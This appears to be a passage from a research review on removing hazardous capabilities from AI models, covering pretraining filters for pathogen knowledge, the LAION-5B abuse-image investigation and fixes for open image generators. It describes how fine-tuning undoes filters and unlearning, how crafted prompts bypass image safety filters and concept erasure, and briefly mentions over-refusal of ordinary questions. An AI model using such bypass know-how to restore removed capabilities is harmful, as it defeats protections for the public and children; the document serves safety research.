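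The next step was a keyword screen, which took little compute. A language model listed key terms from the hazardous documents, and a simple program searched the pretraining data for them. According to the *Deep Ignorance* project summary, the list had about 6,000 terms and the search covered more than 400 million documents. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data.

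A word search can flag harmless documents, since a news story about an outbreak can easily contain two listed terms. The researchers therefore trained a classifier, a small model, to identify which flagged documents were hazardous. Because the classifier ran only on flagged documents, the whole process added only 0.83% to the computing used for training. It took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

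They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model saw all the data and others saw filtered versions. The strong filter removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the pretraining set, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in a short final stage on higher-quality material.

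Finally, the researchers tested what knowledge the models had lost. WMDP-Bio was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model being tested rates each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
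| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests, so in the second format the strong filter left the model with no measurable knowledge. General ability hardly changed.

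Filtering out a subject is more likely to weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects than its general knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of small models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They measured loss, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting the right answer. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general ones. A developer who filters out pathogen research should therefore check ordinary biology separately, because a general average could hide the damage.

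### How much fine-tuning a filter withstands

*Deep Ignorance* tested its models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents for 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens) and by manipulating their internal activations. The filtered models were the most resistant in all cases but one, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breakers. This makes filtering attractive for customisers, who won't restore the knowledge by accident when they train a model on customer letters, for example.

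*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. *Deep Ignorance* also describes computing as a small obstacle and suggests that data may be a larger one. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. But *Deep Ignorance* doesn't establish how good an attacker's data would have to be.

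For some models, the data left out of training is easy to find. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them openly, and some leave out viral data as a precaution. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) pointed out that nobody had fully tested whether this protection survives fine-tuning.

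Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran such a test on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved with size only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore worked well until the models were fine-tuned on the removed sequences, which restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing for this cost only $47 to $79.

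The filter's effect also varied across virus families. In the largest model, most of the drop in performance on viral proteins came from the retrovirus family, while mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse. An average over all viruses would have hidden this difference, so a developer needs to test the model on the specific hazard the red team found.

Experiments with medical text gave less encouraging results for removing whole documents than *Deep Ignorance* did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that, in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, about 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to undo the filter. Both teams counted a filter as undone once the model predicted medical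 papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model might reach that point by learning the papers' vocabulary and style before it can answer medical questions, so these figures may understate the protection.

### Stronger ways to filter

Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their classifier marked the medical parts of a text, and they replaced those parts with a placeholder during training. This removes a medical passage from an otherwise harmless article and keeps the rest. The classifier needs context, since the word "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

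The finer filter worked much better than removing whole documents. In the largest model, it reduced performance on medical text to the level an unfiltered model would have reached with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with 1/30 for removing whole documents. Undoing the finer filter's effect also took about 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning.

Filtering can make refusal training easier or harder, depending on what the developer removes. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that combines filtering with refusal training should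 therefore measure again how often the model refuses ordinary questions.

Glarou and Jaggi supplemented document filtering by training the model against some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make that text less likely. In the largest model, an attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens to restore medical performance, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. That is still only 0.01% of the pretraining token count, and the researchers haven't tested the method on dangerous knowledge or on larger models.

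### Hazardous text supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that somebody gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely stopped them from using an abstract in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

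How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Casper and colleagues point out that someone with the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. A model connected to the web is more worrying because it might find the paper itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the researchers think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be worse at finding such papers, but the researchers know of no direct test of this in large models.

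### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks like a counterexample. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this had helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs similarly on general tests but had no such cut in its biology data. They trained both models not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't distort the scores.

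On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini. It should have done worse if halving the biology data had worked, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the cut had no substantial effect. They also saw a possible benefit, because if the extra biology text had given o4-mini no advantage, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it.

OpenAI didn't report on a version of gpt-oss trained without the filters, so explanations for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* are partly conjecture. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little text. If 100 documents explain a laboratory technique and a developer removes half of them at random, the model can still learn the technique from the remaining 50 or so. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have removed every document that contained two listed terms.

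OpenAI's comparison may also have tested less than it seems to, because Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's training used the GPT-4o filters too. If it did, the two models differed only in the halving, and comparing them can't show whether the filters worked. The *Deep Ignorance* comparison is cleaner because its models had the same design and differed only in their data.

The tests also differ. WMDP-Bio mostly tests factual knowledge, while OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. A strong reasoning model might do these tasks using general biology knowledge that no sensible filter would remove.

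Model size is a weaker explanation. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a larger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. But Rathi and Radford, like Maiwald and colleagues, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew. Their largest models were far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so the trend might not hold at that size.

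A result from Anthropic lies between the two. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about weapons of mass destruction and trained new models on the remaining data. Filtering cut the models' margin over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved their useful abilities. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the equivalent margin by 42% on multiple-choice questions and eliminated it in the other format. The comparison is rough because the tests differed.

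Outsiders can't easily find out why one company's filter works better than another's. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed and how much computing the filtering took. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large AI companies could afford this kind of research but were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

### Why hacking skill is harder to filter

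If the red team finds that a model can break into a company's network, the developer might remove hacking tutorials and published attack code. But the model would still learn to program from millions of ordinary documents. To exploit a software flaw, an attacker has to read the code, notice the mistake and test what happens, much as a programmer does to repair it.

Pathogen knowledge is easier to isolate than cybersecurity knowledge because more of it consists of particular facts in a specialised literature. A model can explain photosynthesis or help a student with genetics without having read about how to make a virus spread more easily. However, if a model had never read about security flaws, it would probably write less secure software and be little use to people who defend networks. This comparison is based on how the two subjects work, not on experimental results.

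Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to automate work that now limits the scale of their operations. Those attackers already know the relevant facts and want a model that can carry out a long series of steps on a computer. Developers deliberately train that ability because it also makes a model useful for software engineering.

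Customisers could also unintentionally restore a model's hacking skills. A security company that fine-tunes an open model to find weaknesses in its clients' systems gives it skills that a criminal could use. When a red-team finding concerns hacking, the developer therefore has to rely more on testing how dangerous the model could become and on deciding whether to release it.

### When the finding comes after pretraining

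Filtering costs little, but the developer has to train a new model to benefit from it. Repeating the 2.1 million H100-hours of training for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, excluding staff and post-training. Few developers will do that for one finding, so they will usually apply the filter when they train their next model.

A developer that learns of the problem during pretraining can still clean the data for the rest of the run, including the final stage, where developers often concentrate specialised material. That should limit further learning, but *Deep Ignorance* doesn't report what happens when only the final stage is clean. The developer could also add Glarou and Jaggi's reverse steps. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, starting these steps 60% of the way through training made medical knowledge harder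 to restore even without a filter. The steps worked better with a filter. The researchers suspect that a larger model might have room to keep the knowledge despite the reverse steps.

Continuing to train a pretrained model on clean text is a poor substitute for filtering the pretraining data, because it doesn't reliably remove what the model has already learned about a hazardous subject. The developer can also try unlearning, which has the weaknesses already described.

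Some developers may prefer to keep the dangerous knowledge available to approved users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a shared core and small modules, each trained on a particular kind of data. Removing a module removes the ability that depends on it. A developer could in principle publish the core and offer a biology module to vetted laboratories on its own servers. However, the developer has to choose the modules before pretraining starts.

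Since pathogens are a known hazard, a developer can build a filter for text about them before any red-teaming. It can also test the filter on small models before committing to a full training run. Rathi and Radford's smallest model had only 61 million parameters. Models that small did so badly on medical exams that their scores couldn't be used to measure the effect of filtering, but their loss on medical text could.

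## Child abuse material in LAION-5B: how it was found and removed

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has to be removed from training data even if a model learns nothing from it, because possessing the images is a crime and every further copy harms the people in them. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train some of the first popular open image generators. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that the dataset included many hundreds of known abuse images.

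### A dataset of links

The German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B in March 2022. It had about 5.85 billion entries, each with an image's web address, a caption and details such as an automatic estimate of whether the image was unsafe to view at work. LAION took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a free index of the web, and used a machine-learning model to discard captions that didn't fit their images.

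LAION-5B contained links to images rather than the images themselves, so developers had to download the images from the websites hosting them before training a model. LAION could therefore say that it had never distributed any images, but a developer that downloaded the full set probably had illegal images on its own disks.

The best-known models trained on LAION-5B are the early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Stability AI, the company behind it, helped fund the dataset, but told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5 and that Stability AI had trained its own models on a filtered part of the dataset (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, 2023). *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the closed generator Midjourney also used part of LAION-5B, and it lists Google's Imagen too. However, Google told 404 Media that only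 the first Imagen, which it never released, had used LAION data. It said that data came from LAION-400M, an older and smaller set.

When LAION launched LAION-5B, it warned that harmful content might remain even in the dataset's "safe mode" and advised against using the dataset for finished products.

### Warnings before the investigation

In 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe documented pornography in LAION-linked images. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) calls their study one of the first of its kind. Also in 2021, LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove links to illegal images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

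In August 2022 someone reported an entry with a disturbing caption to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed the entry anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers were flagging other images in online forums from April 2023. Yet Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist said that people had spent a lot of time searching for abuse images and had found none.

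Thiel explained this uncertainty in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The law forbids ordinary researchers to search for such images, so the evidence was anecdotes and suspicious captions, and nobody had measured the problem.

### How the Stanford team searched without looking

The team used hashes to recognise abuse images without viewing them. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images they have already identified as abuse. If a new file's hash matches one on the list, the file is almost certainly a copy of that image.

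A cryptographic hash of an image changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash describes what the image looks like and stays similar if someone resizes or recompresses the image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) calls the industry standard, uses perceptual hashes.

Thiel's team began in September 2023, after an outside researcher sent them some suspicious entries. PhotoDNA recognised none of them, but the team went on to search the dataset more systematically. By default, PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second, and at that speed checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken 37 years. The team therefore had to choose what to check:

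1. **Narrowing.** They started with images that LAION's own software had rated as most likely to be unsafe.
2. **Matching.** They sent the addresses of those images to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and compared its hash with those of known abuse images. The team didn't download the images.
3. **Confirmation.** They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully view such material. C3P confirmed real cases and rejected errors.
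4. **Near neighbours.** The dataset came with a numerical description of each image, which places images with similar content close together. The team used the confirmed cases to find hundreds of thousands of further candidates, and ran those through PhotoDNA.
5. **Unknown images.** Hash lists can't contain an image that no organisation has catalogued. The team used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, to pick out likely cases among images that PhotoDNA hadn't flagged, and sent the strongest to C3P.
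6. **Exact copies.** They compared cryptographic hashes already in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material in the United States.

The PhotoDNA matches were confirmed before the search for neighbours because searching from a harmless image matched by mistake would have returned similar harmless images.

### 3,226 suspected, 1,008 confirmed

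The team found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The suspected items made up about one entry in 1.8 million.

Both figures are lower bounds on what the dataset had linked to. The hash lists are incomplete, and LAION's unsafe ratings sometimes missed images that the team should have checked. About 30% of the links the team tried were dead, so it couldn't examine those images. If abuse images were equally common among the dead links, the true total would be about 43% higher (1 ÷ 0.7). They were probably more common there, because websites take down abuse images when they learn of them. Thiel guessed that the total was two to five times what his team had found, though he called this a gut feeling.

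Dead links matter because a developer that fetched the images in 2022 would have trained on pictures that nobody could check in late 2023.

### Withdrawal and a cleaned successor

LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023 (LAION, 2023), the day before Stanford published the report. LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. Earlier notice would have allowed LAION to take the links down sooner.

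Before the first release, LAION had filtered its data by using a machine-learning model to look for images that matched a set of keywords, but it had not used hash lists. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense. He told Hendrix that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the dataset.

LAION worked with C3P, Stanford, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) on the replacement dataset, Re-LAION-5B, released on August 30, 2024. British prosecutors allow the IWF to view and hold abuse images for its work. LAION (2024) explains that it had calculated cryptographic hashes of the original images in early 2023 to stop people from planting false images. It compared those hashes with its partners' lists, which let it remove suspect links without opening them.

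C3P and the IWF together supplied 16.2 million hashes, which produced 1,147 matches. A much shorter list from Thiel produced 1,714. LAION gives the combined total as 2,236 links, which is less than the sum of the two counts, presumably because the lists overlapped. It removed all of these links, along with others that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, and says the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. It is an upper bound on working links that the partners already knew about, since many of the 2,236 were probably dead, but not on the total number of abuse images in the dataset. LAION's method missed images that nobody had catalogued, and known images that someone had resized or recompressed. By LAION's counts, at least 1,089 of the links came only from Thiel's list, so the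 two organisations' 16.2 million hashes missed nearly half of the links that LAION removed.

Publishing a cleaned version also risked revealing which links had been deleted, and Thiel had worried that a public record of them would serve as a guide to the abuse images. To obscure those links, LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time. One version of Re-LAION-5B has about 65 million fewer entries than the original, and a stricter version, which leaves out most pornography, has about 176 million fewer. Researchers have to give their affiliation before downloading either version.

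LAION concluded that automatic filters alone could not keep abuse images out of a dataset collected from the web, and advised other dataset builders to get hash lists from expert organisations.

### Old copies and trained models

Re-LAION-5B did not change the copies of LAION-5B that people already had. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority hosts the images, so nobody can recall them. LAION urged people to delete or clean their copies. Anyone with an old copy can remove every entry that is missing from the new version without learning which of those entries were suspect, but each holder has to choose to do this.

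Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, not the datasets, and that people had probably built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5. He recommended that platforms stop distributing any of these models that lacked safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face.

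404 Media counted five cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission had made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. Such an order can't remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

### How much the abuse images taught the models

Before the Stanford study, the usual explanation for AI-generated child abuse images was that models combined what they had learned about children from ordinary photographs with what they had learned about sexual activity from adult pornography. Image generators routinely combine ideas in this way. For example, a model can draw an astronaut on a horse even if none of its training images show one.

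Thiel found that some models had also trained on links to real abuse images, but he did not establish how much difference this had made. He wrote that the images probably had some influence, but that their presence did not prove a drastic effect beyond the model's ability to combine concepts. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare two models that differed only in whether their training data included the abuse images, and few could lawfully run that experiment. After publication, Thiel said that researchers still needed to study how the material had affected Stable Diffusion 1.5.

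Early Stable Diffusion models could probably produce abuse images mainly because they combined what they had learned from pornography with what they had learned from ordinary pictures of children. They trained on a great deal of the first and many of the second, while the few thousand abuse images were a tiny part of a dataset of billions. Thiel cited the same mixture when he explained why the models could produce such images.

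Training a model on real abuse images could seriously harm a child shown in them, even if the images have little effect on the model's abilities on average. Some of the images appeared in the dataset repeatedly, and Thiel warned that repetition makes a model more likely to produce pictures resembling the real child.

If the combination theory is mostly right, a developer that removes every known abuse image will meet its legal duty but still have a model that can generate new ones. Thiel therefore proposed larger changes to training data, such as removing explicit material or images of children. Removing images of children is hard. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested automatic ways of finding children in pictures. In a collection of 34 million images of faces, the chosen method found 87.3% of the images with children, which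 would leave about 519,000 in the dataset. The paper also estimated that labelling the English part of LAION-5B one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. A developer could shorten that by running many machines in parallel, but would still have to pay for all the computing.

### Abuse images in other datasets

Fortune (2023) noted that Stanford scanned only LAION's data. Other datasets draw on the same sources. CommonPool, which its creators intended as a follow-up to LAION-5B, also comes from Common Crawl. The two datasets overlap substantially, but removing a link from LAION-5B doesn't remove it from CommonPool.

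In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported on NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. C3P's report, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, describes nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abuse material or otherwise harmful images of minors. That is about one in a thousand, a far higher share than Thiel found in LAION-5B, though NudeNet's creators had deliberately collected nude images. The dataset had been available since June 2019, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a detector trained on it. C3P had the identified images removed from the site that distributed them.

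A count of hash matches can be misleading, as Amazon's reports show. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and most came from Amazon, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had been scanning its training data for known images of real victims, but many people took the rise for a surge in AI-generated abuse images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, attributes the confusion partly to NCMEC's reporting form, which had one "Generative AI" box for very different situations.

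Most of the matches were also wrong. In a letter to the US Senate in April, Amazon (2026) reported that it had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025 and removed them before training. Human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 of them as CSAM, and Amazon withdrew the other 99.6% of its reports. It had deliberately set its scanner to accept loose matches. This is sensible for cleaning training data, since a model loses little if a million harmless images are missing, but it makes for poor crime reports. NCMEC said that Amazon's reports gave it almost nothing to investigate. Amazon has since supplied web addresses for confirmed items where it had them.

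Google and OpenAI also told Bloomberg they had found possible abuse images in their training data and reported them. Meta and Anthropic said they scan for such images, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. Outsiders can't check these accounts because the companies don't publish the data. Thiel could investigate LAION-5B only because it was public, and he suspected that models trained on private datasets had the same problem to varying degrees. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model trained on private data has to rely on the developer's search for abuse images.

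## Fixing image models that will be released openly

Removing known abuse images from the training data doesn't stop a model from generating new ones, so developers of open image models have tried other fixes in separate software, the data, or the weights.

### The output filter in early Stable Diffusion

The first versions of Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, a separate program that checked each picture after the model generated it. The filter converted the picture to a numerical description, compared this with the descriptions of certain forbidden concepts, and blocked the picture if it was too similar to any of them.

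*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) examined the filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers had to reverse-engineer it because its developers had documented it poorly and obscured how it worked. The filter was meant to block sexual content but did not check for violence or gore, and the researchers easily got disturbing pictures past it. They urged developers to publish and document such filters fully so that others could improve them.

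Better documentation helps businesses that want to use the filter, but someone who wants to make abuse images can leave the filter out, as they can any safeguard outside the weights.

Defences that steer the model while it generates an image are just as easy to omit. *SteerDiff* (2024) introduces one such defence and tests it against prompts designed to produce nudity despite safeguards. The prompts succeeded 25.36% of the time against this defence, and more often against the others in the comparison.

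### Filtering out sexual images before training

Stability AI removed nude and pornographic images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. According to The Verge (2022), Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, said the reason was the risk of child abuse images. A model that has seen little nudity is less able to combine it with images of children.

Stability AI used a detector from LAION that scored how likely each image was to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. The model card, which Apple copied in *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base* on Hugging Face, gives the threshold as 0.1. This is very strict. If the scores were accurate probabilities, four out of five images scoring 0.2 would be harmless, but the filter would discard them all. Many of the harmless images would probably be ordinary pictures of people, such as swimmers and dancers, which a model needs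 in order to learn to draw bodies well.

Users protested, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* attributes their anger partly to the removal of most sexual content from the training data. People also complained that the model could no longer imitate particular artists. Mostaque said that the company hadn't removed those artists' work and blamed a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. Because Stability AI changed the encoder and the data at the same time, the complaints don't show how much the filter reduced quality.

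Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes in version 2.1. According to *Stable Diffusion v1 vs v2*, a set of notes by a user, aisuko, version 2.1 started from 2.0 and trained for another 55,000 steps with the filter's threshold at 0.1, then 155,000 steps with it at 0.98. At 0.98, the filter removed only images that the detector was almost certain were unsafe, so about three quarters of the extra training used hardly any filtering.

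Users had a lot of bargaining power because anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using version 1.5. Filtering also protects less against pornography than against pathogens. *Deep Ignorance* suggested that an attacker might struggle to find good data on biological weapons, but pornography is easy to find and can be put back through fine-tuning.

### Keeping children and sexual content apart

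In April 2024, Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, launched a set of principles called Safety by Design. The principles recommend that developers keep images of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content, so that the model is less likely to combine the two.

The developer of a general-purpose image generator can leave out sexual content and keep pictures of families and classrooms, while the developer of a generator for adult content can leave out children. Both kinds of content are hard to remove completely. In the face-image study described earlier, the best automatic method for finding pictures of children missed about one in eight. The separation also ends once somebody fine-tunes the model on the content that was left out.

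Ten companies signed up at the launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). By March 2025 the image-software company Invoke had joined them, according to Thorn (2025). Meta (2024) promised to apply the principles "as appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

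The signatories also agreed to publish their progress, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) presented the first annual update that October. Amazon's and Anthropic's separate disclosures about their training data concern known abuse images, so they don't show whether either company kept ordinary pictures of children apart from adult pornography.

Several developers of popular open image models, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Black Forest Labs, were not among the eleven signatories, though Black Forest Labs says it follows best practices from Thorn.

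### Erasing a concept from the weights

If a model has already learned a concept, the developer can try to erase it by changing the weights. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) treats concept erasure as a form of unlearning and lists it alongside safety filters as a defence against sexual images.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. To do this, it predicts the noise in the current picture. Let ε(*x*, *c*) be its prediction for picture *x* when the prompt is *c*, and ε(*x*) its prediction without a prompt. The difference, ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*), is the prompt's influence on that step.

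One method of erasure fine-tunes the model so that, when *c* is the unwanted concept, its new prediction is:

ε(*x*) − η[ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)]

Both predictions in the formula come from the original model, and η is a positive number that sets how strongly the concept is erased. The minus sign before η reverses the prompt's influence, so asking for the concept now pushes the image away from it. Unlike an output filter, this change is in the weights that users download.

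Concept-removal training teaches a model a new response to certain prompts, but the model may still be able to draw the concept when prompted another way. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) tested several removal methods without access to the models' internals and found that specially built prompts could bring back content the methods were supposed to have removed.

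An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. Developers usually erase a concept by fine-tuning, so there is little reason to expect the erasure to survive an attacker's fine-tuning any better than a language model's refusals do.

### What Black Forest Labs tested before releasing FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs combined several of these fixes in FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight models that generate and edit images. The largest has 32 billion parameters and the other four have between 4 and 9 billion. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filtered nude and pornographic images out of the pretraining data and worked with the IWF to remove known abuse images. It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. The fine-tuning covered not only images generated from text but also edits to uploaded photographs,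 which can show real people.

Before each release, an outside company, Cinder, tested whether the model would produce child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts and had people judge the results. It tested early, intermediate and final versions, so Black Forest Labs could see what each round of training had achieved and adjust the next.

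The safety fine-tuning reduced what the company calls vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, leaving between 2 and 23 for every 100 there had been. Cinder also ran the tests on other companies' open image models, and the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as those did. The smaller FLUX.2 models did best.

This is good evidence that the fixes help when people use the models as published, although Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and chose how to present them. Its chart shows each model's failure rate only relative to the worst model's, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell whether a tenfold improvement means a fall from 50% of prompts to 5% or from 5% to 0.5%. The company also doesn't report how often the models spoil a harmless request, such as a picture of a family at the beach.

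Cinder tested the models after Black Forest Labs' own fine-tuning, but nobody fine-tuned them as an attacker would. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how well the models resist such fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power that an attacker needs, but hasn't published a measurement of the increase.

Black Forest Labs says it releases its most capable open models under licences that require users to run filters. The two 4-billion-parameter models come under Apache 2.0, which has no such requirement. The company expects its smaller models, including these two, to be the ones people run most widely on their own machines, so the protection in these two models' weights matters most.

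### Generated abuse images in 2025 and 2026

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026, IWF analysts counted 6,310 AI-generated images, more images than in all of 2025 (International Business Times UK, *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*, 2026).

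Although the total rose in 2025, the number of still images fell by about a third that year before rising sharply in 2026. The 14% rise to 8,029 implies a total of about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of it still images, and subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves 4,586 images. The figures cover only what the IWF's analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. Debi Fry of Childlight, a child-safety research institute, cautioned that better detection and reporting might explain some of the recent growth.

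The totals don't show which models offenders used, but the analysts' other observations point to open ones. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that several open video models released in 2025 immediately became popular with offenders. In December 2025 the analysts examined a dark-web forum that offered 202 specialised models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. The Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) attributes much of the growth in this material to small fine-tuned add-ons, which are easy to share and can run offline.

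Those add-ons are a serious problem for the fixes described so far. Suppressing a concept in the published model can stop somebody who types a request, but the people on that forum were trading models that others had already altered. A developer would have to test a fix after hostile fine-tuning to know whether it helps against those people.

### Why developers can't test the fix directly

Making or possessing AI-generated abuse images is illegal in the UK, so a tester who asks a model for such an image may commit a crime if the safeguard fails. Ministers acknowledged this when they proposed changing the law. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that developers could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked.

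Worst-case fine-tuning tests also raise a legal problem for image models. OpenAI could lawfully train a private copy of gpt-oss to answer dangerous biology questions, but an equivalent test of an image model would mean building a model to produce child abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years. Other sections create the same offence in Scotland and Northern Ireland. None of these sections had come into force by late August 2026.

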